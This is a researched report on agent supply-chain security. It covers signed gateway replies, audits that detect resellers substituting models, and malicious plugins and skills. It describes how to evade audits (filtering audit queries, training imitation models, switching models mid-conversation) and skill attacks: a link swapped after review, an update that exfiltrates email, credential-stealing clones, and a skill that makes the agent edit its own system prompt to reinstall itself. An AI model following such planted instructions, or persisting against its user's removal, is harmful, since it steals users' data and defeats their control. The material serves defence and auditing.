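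Honest gateways also change replies when they convert them from one provider's format to another's, which would break a signature over the whole text. Luo and colleagues' system, sign-c, instead signs only the parts that an agent executes, after putting them into a standard form that survives reformatting. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. In their tests on a widely used open-source gateway, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no legitimate ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds on a ten-second reply.

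A dishonest gateway could also remove the signature and pass the reply on as if it had never been signed. Sign-c prevents this by keeping track of which routes should carry signatures, so a missing one causes a visible failure. Under a proposal submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, providers would announce in a public record under their own domain whether they sign every response. But the proposed signature covers the exact bytes of the response, so a gateway that converts formats would also have to pass along the original.

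Even when signatures work, they don't prevent a gateway from reading the traffic. A signature on the reply alone doesn't show that the model received the right question. A gateway could change the total on an invoice before forwarding it, then return a genuine, signed answer about the wrong total. Sign-c therefore signs requests too. Its signature on the reply covers only what an agent executes, so it would cover the model's opinion on the €380 only if the model delivered that opinion as a tool call rather than as plain text.

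No major provider appears to offer signed replies yet. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026, Luo and colleagues found none in May, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised in October, still says providers have not shipped them. The obstacles are mostly practical. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed statements that can follow a reply through several gateways, lists what still needs agreement, such as how an agent finds the right keys, and describes none of it as an open problem in cryptography. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that providers and gateways also need a reason to take part, and offers a LiteLLM-compatible prototype of defences they could adopt in stages, each useful on its own. Until providers sign their replies, a company that needs to know a tool call came unaltered from the provider has to connect that step of its agent directly to the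 provider.

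## Checking which model a remote service is running

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the customer named and paid for. A gateway that passes every tool call through unaltered can still cheat its customers this way by sending their requests to a cheaper model. The customer loses security as well as money. For example, a company may have chosen a model because it resists planted instructions. After a substitution, the company loses that protection, but its logs still show the name of the model it requested.

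Several other changes can look like a swapped model from outside. A provider can run a quantized, or compressed, version of the right model, which costs less and usually gives only slightly different answers. It can also change the settings, for example by shortening the limit on reasoning or adding a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the customer's own). Or it can update the version behind a name without intending to deceive anyone, as happens with aliases. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of substitution that includes undisclosed quantization. Customers may have good reason to complain about undisclosed quantization, but a test that catches a swapped model often misses a quantized one.

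A buyer who sees only text can't tell which model a service is running by comparing two answers, because a model picks its words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues turned it off and put 100 questions to several services and to the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attribute to small differences in how graphics processors calculate and how each provider's software works.

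The buyer has to look for patterns across many answers, but legitimate differences in how providers run the same model also change those patterns. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that offered the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. They could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software rather than to different models.

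### An audit of unofficial resellers

The best-known evidence of substitution is *Real Money, Fake Models*, published in March 2026 by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. They studied "shadow APIs", services that resell frontier models in regions the official providers exclude, without documenting where they get their access. OpenRouter isn't one, because it discloses its routing. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Any of those papers may have attributed results to a model that didn't produce them.

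They audited three of the services closely in late 2025, testing eight models at each, for 24 endpoints in total. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a few specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than they should have. At two of the services, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

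Only four of the 11 mismatches pointed to another company's model. The other seven pointed to a different model from the same company. In two of those seven, LLMmap identified a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A dishonest reseller would have little reason to substitute a larger model, so LLMmap probably confused some closely related models. In a controlled test, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, but that test included only three honest models.

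The largest fall in accuracy in the study was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The model scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints passed the fingerprint check as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the fall is not evidence that they substituted another model. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

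A gap in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but not why. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only when the answers match a specific other model, and even then they say that the match supports substitution without proving it or showing intent. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, for instance, still scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below GPT-5 on a difficult maths competition, which is hard to explain if such a small model had written the answers.

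A customer needs less proof to decide whether to keep using a reseller than to accuse it of fraud, because a service that halves a model's accuracy on medical questions is unsuitable whatever the cause. Price had no detectable relationship with lost accuracy across 24 endpoints, though a sample that small could only have revealed a strong one.

### Names, writing style and benchmarks

The simplest audit is to ask the model what it is. This works only if the model can identify itself correctly and hasn't been instructed to answer otherwise. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only a family name or a developer, and answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also give the model a false name in the system prompt. Even without such an instruction, a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations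 in one recent experiment.

Text classifiers can identify a model by its writing style. An auditor collects answers from several known models, trains a classifier to tell them apart and then gives it the service's answers. In earlier work, this method was about 98% accurate for unrelated models and about 80% accurate for a larger and a smaller model from the same series. But when Cai and colleagues used it to tell four models from their quantized versions, it was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. The classifier also needs sample answers from the likely substitutes, and a provider can change the style of a model's answers by rewriting them.

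Benchmarks, too, can fail to detect a substituted model. The full version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and a quantized version scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

A two-sample test checks whether the service's answers and a trusted set of answers could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to language models by comparing how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.

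Suppose a prompt asks for one digit. The official model answers 7 in 80% of cases and 3 in the rest, while the service gives each digit half the time. Two official answers then agree 68% of the time, two of the service's answers agree 50% of the time, and one from each also agree 50% of the time. The distance between the two is

0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18

An auditor can test whether two sources run the same model by measuring the distance between their sets of answers. If the models were identical, this distance would be zero apart from chance. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the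 auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial services in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Of 31 endpoints offering Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some of these differences were larger than those between two entirely different models, so the size of a difference doesn't reveal its cause.

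The test assumes that both sides use the same settings, and small differences can produce wrong results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the test flagged the service every time. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. A dishonest provider can also evade the test by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of its quantized version, the test detected the substitution no more often than it would raise a false alarm.

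Zhu and colleagues propose a rank test. The auditor sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model, then uses the local copy to score how unlikely the words in each answer are. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the local copy's answers. Over 100 prompts, the ranks, scaled to between 0 and 1, should therefore spread evenly, and clustered ranks suggest a different model.

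The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a provider can't easily recognise the audit. But the auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out auditing Claude and GPT models. Averaged over all possible shares of substituted traffic, the method detected 4-bit quantized versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knew how it worked.

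*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests compare patterns of answers and don't use a shared sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If a provider disclosed the seed, an auditor with the weights could repeat those choices and make a much stricter comparison. Cai and colleagues consider comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word the strongest software check, but this also requires the provider's cooperation.

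When an agent's model calls a tool, some services return only the call and drop the surrounding text, which leaves less for text-based tests to examine. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. Models have stable preferences among such tools. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models.

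AgentProv was also less likely to mistake an honest provider's added system prompt for a substituted model. Such a prompt changes the wording of the answers but usually not the choice of tool. In tests on five models with added system prompts, AgentProv wrongly reported substitution 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 53% for the rank test. However, an audit takes 1,000 calls to the service, and the auditor needs the same number of answers from a trusted copy of the model.

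### Catching partial substitution

A provider that expects audits can substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call this dilution, and designed an audit called IRIS to detect it. IRIS prompts the service for random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model.

The auditor first collects answers from the official model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on them to score how unusual each answer would be for the official model. The auditor sets a threshold that the official model's answers rarely exceed. An answer that scores above it is called a "tell".

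The auditor can then work out how many queries the audit needs before sending any to the service. Suppose the service sends a share *ε* of requests to the cheaper model, and a share *q* of that model's answers are tells. The chance of seeing no tell in *m* queries is at most (1 − *εq*)^*m*. To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough to have

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

If a service diverts 10% of its requests to another model, and half of that model's answers are tells (answers the official model rarely gives), about 60 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. If only 0.05% of the official model's answers are tells, a service that always uses the official model has at most a 3% chance of producing one in those 60 queries.

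When the two models are very similar, tells no longer separate them well. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*, so catching a provider that diverts half as many requests takes four times as many queries instead of twice as many.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 272 ordered pairs of 17 models from OpenRouter by mixing real answers from one model into those of the other. For the 218 pairs that differed enough, IRIS used 80 queries and detected the mixing 85% of the time on average when 30% of the answers came from the substitute, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. When IRIS had already seen the substitute, its estimate of the substitute's share was off by about four percentage points. The other 54 pairs included many closely related models. This gap matters because a provider's own cheaper model is an obvious substitute.

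Requests for random numbers are also unusual in normal traffic. The experiment in which DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT tested whether a simple classifier could recognise audit questions. After seeing examples of each type, the classifier recognised 98% of audit questions and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests. A provider could use such a filter to send audits to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

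### Faking a fingerprint

A provider can also train the cheap model to pass the audit. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and Wang showed that a small amount of extra training can make a weak model imitate a stronger one on the kinds of questions auditors ask. They assumed the provider knew the audit method and the type of question, but not the exact questions.

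A Gemma 2B model trained to imitate Gemma 7B passed LLMmap's check 95% of the time, while the real Gemma 7B passed 92% of the time. In two other model families, the imitations passed 76% and 80% of the time. A text classifier accepted 59% to 71% of the imitations' answers. The imitations did worse on Gao and colleagues' test, passing 23% to 60% of the time, but the weak models had already passed it 7% to 43% of the time before training.

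It was harder to fool LLMmap with an imitation of another company's model. LLMmap accepted such imitations at most 6% of the time, but a text classifier accepted more than 95% of their answers. All the models were small and dated from 2024, so it is unclear how well such imitation would work with today's frontier models. The training didn't make the weak models more capable. On school maths problems, the Gemma imitation scored 9%, compared with 50% for the model it was imitating. Customers can therefore usefully supplement a fingerprint check with private test questions from their own work.

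### Switching models during a conversation

Most of these audits collect their trusted answers in new conversations. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that audits can fail for this reason when a reseller serves the first few turns with the right model and then switches. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, so later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns contained 79% of the input, and switching after turn 4 saved the reseller 52% to 61% of its costs.

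A model that takes over a conversation picks up the style of the earlier answers. The table shows how often a text classifier recognised that the answer at turn 5 did not come from the claimed model. The classifier in the last column had also trained on conversations in which the model changed partway through.

| Claimed model → substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After a switch | After a switch, retrained classifier |
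|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The effect was much stronger for Sonnet than for Sol, except when MiniMax was the substitute. Retraining helped little with Haiku or with MiniMax, which was not in the classifier's training data.

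Tian traced the effect to the substitute imitating the earlier answers, though direct copying explained very little of it. Much of the effect disappeared when another model restated those answers in its own words. When the earlier answers were in a third model's style, the substitute's answers became more like that model's.

Long conversations also cause tests to flag honest services. Random-number questions caught every substitute, but they also flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma 27B in all of them. In new conversations, Gemma chose 3 as its random digit in 94% of cases, but in long ones it chose 7 in 77% of cases. When Tian tried Gao and colleagues' test with trusted answers from new conversations, it rejected all nine honest models, in 55% to 100% of attempts.

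Tian's solution is to give the trusted answers the same history. In a test called LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times and checks where the service's reply ranks among the official replies. A classifier scores how much each reply resembles the claimed model. With *m* official replies and no ties, the rank is

*u* = (number of official replies that score lower + *V*) / (*m* + 1)

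where *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, its reply is just one more reply from the same model, so every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A low rank means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the official replies do. To combine several turns, the auditor adds up the natural logarithms of the ranks and multiplies the sum by −2, which gives Fisher's statistic.

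Suppose an auditor checks four turns, with four official replies for each, and gets ranks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A rank below 0.20 means the service's reply scored lower than all four official replies, and 0.20 is the upper edge of that range.

−2 × (ln 0.10 + ln 0.20 + ln 0.15 + ln 0.10) ≈ 16.2

For four turns, the critical value at the 5% level is 15.5, so the auditor rejects the service's claim. An honest service would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time. No single turn would have been enough, because none of the ranks is below 0.05.

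The service failed by a narrow margin. If the last rank had been 0.15 instead of 0.10, the statistic would have been 15.4 and the service would have passed. The reply would still have scored below all four official ones, and only the random number *V* would have been different. Using more official replies per turn reduces the effect of this randomness.

In tests with Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of sessions that really used the claimed model and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A reseller can't recognise the audit because it sees only the customer's normal conversation.

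The auditor has to use the same settings as the service and collect the official replies at about the same time as the service's replies. In an earlier run with a delay of two to four days, LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, although that run also used a different reasoning setting. The auditor also needs access to the official model, which many customers of unofficial resellers lack.

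Resellers can also weaken the test. If they substitute another model in only a quarter of the later turns, chosen at random, LINEUP detects it about 35% of the time after eight turns. A reseller that knows the scoring method can generate eight answers and return the one that looks most genuine, which cut detection from 90% to 78% in tests on open models. This makes its output eight times as expensive, which would use up much of the saving.

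### When switching is part of the service

All these audits need a claim to test. An agent that asks for "auto" does not name a model, so a reply from a cheap model is a substitution only if the gateway mislabels it. The customer therefore has to save the model name the gateway attaches to each reply and test whether it is correct, because the gateway can falsify it.

Checking every model in a large pool takes many queries and makes a false alarm more likely. Checking each of the 43 models in Microsoft's pool with 80 IRIS queries would take 3,440 queries. At a false alarm rate of 1.7% per model, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be about 52%.

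Open switching also produces the mixed conversations that Tian studied. If a gateway switches a conversation from Sonnet to Haiku and discloses it, Haiku's replies may still read partly like Sonnet's, and a text classifier could wrongly reject the honest label. LINEUP can handle this because the auditor can send the same mixed history to whichever model is on the label. In principle, the auditor can combine ranks for different models in one Fisher's statistic, because every rank is equally likely for each model if the service is honest. But the auditor then needs official access to every model in the pool.

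An honest gateway operator can also be blamed when a provider switches models. For example, a provider's safety check might send one of the invoice agent's bills to a substitute model, which the provider names in its response. If the gateway loses that name while converting the response to another format, the customer sees the requested model's name on the substitute's answer.

Tian's results come from chat, and there is little evidence about agents. In a small trial with an agent-style system prompt, LINEUP worked about as well as before, but only 1% of the replies contained a tool call and no tools ran.

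### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation can identify a model without inferring it from its answers. On some chips, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors, the kind of sealed area proposed for gateways can hold the model. A signed statement then gives digests of the software and weights loaded there. A customer checks the signature, compares the digests with published ones and sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area. Without that connection, a provider could show a statement from one machine and answer from another.

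Such a statement could prove that a particular set of weights was used to answer a request, which no audit based on text can do. It would also reveal quantization and partial substitution, since any change to the weights changes the digest. It would not show that the weights are free of backdoors. It also would not show who made them without something like a signature on the model file. Running only the gateway in a sealed area would prove what the gateway's software does, but not which model answers the requests it forwards.

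Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100. With 64 requests at a time, output fell by 2.88%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15.38%. Providers care most about performance under heavy load, so the slowdown looks acceptable. But frontier models run on many chips at once, and this test is weak evidence of how much they would slow down.

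Adoption is the larger obstacle. Providers need suitable hardware and have to offer attestation to their customers. Outsiders also have to be able to inspect the software that runs the model, or the software's digest is of little use to them. Anyone can compute the expected digest of an open-weight model from the published file. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the developer would have to publish a digest for each version, and customers would have to trust that it belongs to the model they think they are buying.

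## Plugins that change after review

After a reviewer reads a plugin and before an agent follows it, the plugin's author can change what the agent will do. So can a new owner of the plugin's address or the owner of a web page it links to. A plugin still looks easier to check than a hosted model, because a skill is often a short text file that anyone can read.

### Why text can act as a program

Agents get plugins from several places. People can install skills from registries such as ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. Many skills are folders that users copy from GitHub. A tool server may run on its vendor's computers or come as a package that the user runs locally.

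*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes tools from skills. A tool provides an operation, while a skill describes when to use tools, in what order, and what to do if something fails. Some skills contain no code, such as a checklist for reviewing a document.

This text can change what the agent does because the agent loads it into the same context as the user's request, and a model can't reliably tell it apart from instructions it should trust. Suppose the invoice agent's document skill includes the sentence "install the PDF library if it is missing". An agent with command-line access can write the install command and run it. The sentence then has the same effect as a line of code, but a scanner that looks only for code won't detect it.

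According to the security company Snyk, a skill installed in OpenClaw gets the agent's access to the command line, files and stored credentials, and can send messages in the user's name. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, a traditional package, also searched for passwords on the machines where they ran, so Snyk overstates the difference when it describes traditional packages as running in isolation. When Snyk looked, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and a GitHub account that was one week old.

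### What the reviewer saw and what the agent runs

The gap between review and use is any difference between what a reviewer examined and what the agent later acts on. It can arise in four main ways.

| What changes after review | Do the plugin's own files change? | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A web page the plugin links to | No | Anyone whose agent opens the page |
| The plugin, through an update | Yes, but out of sight if they are on a vendor's server | Anyone who installs the update, or every user of the server |
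| The owner of the plugin's repository | Yes, if the new owner replaces them | Anyone who downloads from the old address |
| A copy of a popular plugin, which the copier alters | Yes | Anyone who installs or updates the copy |

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found the same delay in many kinds of attack, with harmful content entering at one point and taking effect later, sometimes in a different component. The sources linked a safeguard to an attack in 660 cases but directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278.

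### A new page behind an old link

In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless test of the first method. The Hacker News (2026) describes the skill, brand-landingpage, as one for building a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it was listed with the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

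Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the file. The file contained instructions for the agent to consult an online documentation page, treat it as authoritative, and install whatever was missing without bothering the user. A well-meaning author might write the same instructions for a new product. The only problem was that the page's domain belonged to AIR, not Google.

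The link first led to the genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, examined the skill's files and passed them. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

From these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents that it had reached. Nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own marketplace of managed skills at the time. Hoppe examined the submission, its review and the file, which are all public. The file was still in the collection in September.

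The method works regardless of the true count. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, and pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. A company can close the gap left by web instructions that change after review by refusing skills that fetch them, or by saving the page in the skill's folder so that the reviewer and the agent read the same text.

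### An update to a trusted plugin

The postmark-mcp tool server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. It worked as described until September 2025, when an update began sending copies of users' emails to an outside address. The original messages still arrived, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined public skills as they stood in June 2026 and found one that still referred to the tool server postmark-mcp after the discovery. Other skills in the same repository depended on that skill without referring to the server directly.

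An update can also add commands that the agent's model never sees. Many agent programs let a plugin attach a command to an event, such as the start of a session, and the program runs the command itself when the event occurs. Li and colleagues found that an update could add such commands to a plugin the user already trusted without a new approval. All seven agent programs they tested were vulnerable. In 1,000 runs that began with the update already installed, the attack had its full effect 77.0% of the time, and the model never blocked it. Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious plugins, and three other checks together missed 47.5% of them.

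Users can pin a plugin to refuse updates, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw that let a swapped plugin past this protection in four coding agents. The invoice company can't refuse updates to its accounting plugin, because the vendor runs the tool server and no file changes on the company's side. A payment limit that the company enforces outside the plugin would still work.

### New owners and altered copies

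Old account names can be reused on GitHub, as deleted ones can on Hugging Face, but on GitHub renaming an account is enough to free its old name. An attacker who registers that name can recreate the repository and control what anyone later downloads from the old address. CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence feed, summarises a study that found 121 skills pointing to seven such repositories. The most popular of these skills had more than 2,000 downloads. An attacker could have controlled all 121 by registering seven account names. The study counted skills that were open to takeover, whether or not anyone had taken them over. AIR has reported 925 hijacked skills, but this count again comes from a company that sells protection against them.

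An attacker who can't take over a popular plugin can copy it. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on skills.sh that the security company Zenity revealed in August 2026. Attackers copied real skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while people installed them. Later they added instructions for agents to search for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

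One family of clones had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims. Anyone who installed a clone early and never updated it would still have the clean version.

Zenity found such skills by running them. Its service gives a skill to a live agent in a sandbox, with fake credentials as bait, and records which sites the agent contacts, what it installs and which files it opens. Zenity (2026), whose figures also come from a vendor, reports dozens of malicious skills, including one with more than 250,000 installs that had reached the top 150 on a popular registry.

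Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still have to delete the copies they installed. Deleting a copy may not be enough, because one skill that Zenity found had the agent edit its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Anyone cleaning up after such a skill has to check the agent's settings as well as its skills folder.

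### What a skill brings with it

A reviewer who reads every line of a skill can still miss most of what it uses. Jia and colleagues downloaded 1,434,046 public skills, about 87% of those listed on the SkillsMP registry on 6 June 2026. They built a program that searches each skill's settings, text and scripts for the other skills, software packages and outside services it depends on, then finds the dependencies of those skills and packages. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 92% of the dependencies the program reported were correct, and it found 98% of the real ones.

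36.6% of the skills depended directly on something else, but only 1.4% had a settings field that could declare such a dependency. Only about 20% gave a version number. 58.73% shared a name with at least one other skill, and the contents nearly always differed, so an instruction to use another skill by name could lead to different skills on two machines.

The most extreme examples were skills that coordinate other skills. One, windows-95-web-designer, lists three skills and no packages, but those skills lead to 1,754 packages. The median skill, however, had only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

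About 30% of the skills with dependencies had a dependency chain that looped back on itself. One Bitcoin suite contains 140 skills that refer to one another. A company that wants to use one of them may have to review the whole suite, and an update to any skill in it can make another review necessary.

Jia and colleagues also searched for text patterns associated with downloading and running remote code, and found them in 6,097 skills or their dependencies. For 3,888 of these, the pattern appeared only in a dependency, so someone who read the skill alone would have missed it. Many of the matches are harmless, since ordinary installers use the same commands.

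Skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious affected only 194 of the 1.43 million skills, and in only 26 of those cases was the malicious skill hidden in a dependency. Of the 3,413 skills that used axios, a popular package that attackers once compromised, 3,345 (98%) did so only through a dependency. These skills didn't necessarily use the compromised version, but the researchers found install instructions that named no version, so a skill with such instructions gets whichever version is available when the package is installed.

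The study covers only public skills on GitHub, and private company skills may be better documented.

### How many skills are malicious

Published rates of malicious skills vary widely. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Paubox, an email security company, reports a much larger scan of almost 900,000 skills that found just over 3,000 malicious ones, or about 0.3%.

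That scan appears to be by ESET, another security company. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) covered ESET's warning of a big rise in malicious skills. Between March and May 2026, the number of malicious skills found rose from around 600 to more than 3,000. But the number scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. More people were publishing malicious skills, or researchers were finding more of them, but a randomly chosen skill was no more likely to be malicious than before.

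Part of the disagreement comes from the scanners. In the study that CraftedSignal summarises, scanners rejected between 3.79% and 41.93% of skills. When the researchers checked whether flagged skills fit the GitHub projects they belonged to, only 0.52% remained suspicious. A skill for managing servers, for example, may legitimately run commands that would look alarming elsewhere. All these rates describe skills on the day of the scan, so a clone that has not yet received its harmful update counts as clean.

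### Loading only what reviewers approved

Shen and colleagues designed SIGIL, a five-step system to make sure that an agent loads exactly the skill reviewers approved.

1. The developer submits the skill with a list of the tools and data it needs. The system computes an identifier from the contents, the developer, the previous version and the time, so any change to the contents gives a new identifier.
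2. At least five auditors put down a deposit and examine the skill, each using whatever method they prefer. They sign a verdict of safe or unsafe, or abstain.
3. The system weighs the votes by each auditor's reputation and compares the result with a threshold, for example 60%. Auditors who voted against the outcome lose money. So do those who approved a skill that later proves malicious.
4. An approved skill enters a registry whose records nobody can change unnoticed. An update has to go through a new audit, and the old version stays available in the meantime.
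5. When an agent requests a skill, a loader checks the contents against the approved record and the skill's permissions against what the user has allowed. Only then does the text reach the model. The model can choose a skill but can't skip the check.

The score in step 3 is

(total reputation of auditors who voted safe) / (total reputation of all auditors who voted safe or unsafe)

Suppose five auditors have reputations of 700, 500, 400, 300 and 100. If the first two vote "safe" and the others vote "unsafe", the score is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60, and the skill passes although three of the five objected. Deposits don't count towards the score, so a rich attacker can't simply buy votes. However, a few auditors with long records can decide the outcome.

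To test the loader, Shen and colleagues altered each of 50 clean skills in five ways. The loader rejected all 250 copies because any alteration changes the digest. When they submitted the same copies as updates, the audit rejected 95.1%, so about 12 would have become approved versions. Fetching and checking a skill took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on where the registry stored its records.

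The audit is the weaker part. In a test on 1,079 skills, a panel of six methods missed 1.5% of malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of harmless ones. If 0.3% of submissions were malicious, as in the large scan, the panel would reject about 15 harmless skills for each malicious one. The real error rates may be higher, because scanners were used to help select the test skills and some of the six methods were themselves scanners. The methods' votes also counted equally, so the test didn't measure the reputation system.

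SIGIL also limits what skills can do together. If an agent loads several at once, it can freely use only the permissions that all of them share, and the user has to approve anything else. This rule stopped 90.2% of attacks in a test with 33 malicious skills. But if one skill reads files and another sends email, the pair may share no permissions, and the user will have to approve each ordinary action. Users will probably approve most of these prompts without looking closely.

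SIGIL would probably not have stopped AIR's skill. The skill's file never changed, so its digest would still have matched after AIR replaced the page behind the link. The permission check might not have helped either, because the skill had a plausible reason to install software and go online. Similarly, the loader can't check the code on a vendor's tool server. SIGIL also assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting power and that every skill goes through the loader. If an employee copies a folder from GitHub into an agent that doesn't require the loader, none of the checks apply.

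### The same skill under another model

A skill's effect also depends on the model that reads it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, found that the success rates of skills with harmful aims but no embedded code varied with the model and the agent program. The harmful pair of skills described earlier was more dangerous on DeepSeek-V4 than on Claude and GPT models.

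A plugin can therefore behave differently after review even when it and everything it links to stay the same. Suppose the invoice company tests its document skill with a model that asks the user before installing anything. The provider then points the alias to a new version, or a router picks a cheaper model, and the new model installs the software without asking. SIGIL's loader would still accept the skill because its digest matches.

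Running a skill in a sandbox has the same limitation. The result applies to the model used in the sandbox, so a skill that behaved well there may behave differently in a customer's agent that uses another model. The commands that Li and colleagues studied are an exception because the agent program runs them without input from the model. A more cautious model therefore gives no protection against them.

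A company can record which models it has tested each skill with and let only those models load it. It would then have to test the document skill with the cheap model that reads most of the invoices, and test it again whenever the provider changes the version behind the alias.

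## Provenance as proof of where a model came from

A test result applies only to the exact component that a company tested, so the company needs a way to recognise that component later and identify who made it. Provenance can supply both, but people use the word for several claims about a downloaded model, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
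|---|---|---|
| These are the publisher's files | A signature that matches them | The publisher may have packaged something harmful |
| The publisher built them this way | A signed record of the process and its inputs | The inputs may include poisoned data |
| They derive from that parent model | The parent's digest in the build record, or a comparison of the weights | The parent may have a backdoor, or later training may have added one |
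| They behave well | Tests of these exact files | The tests may not have included the trigger |

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, treats all such claims as having the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A signature proves that A made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. Customers can stop trusting A if it turns out to be false.

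### Signing a model made of many files

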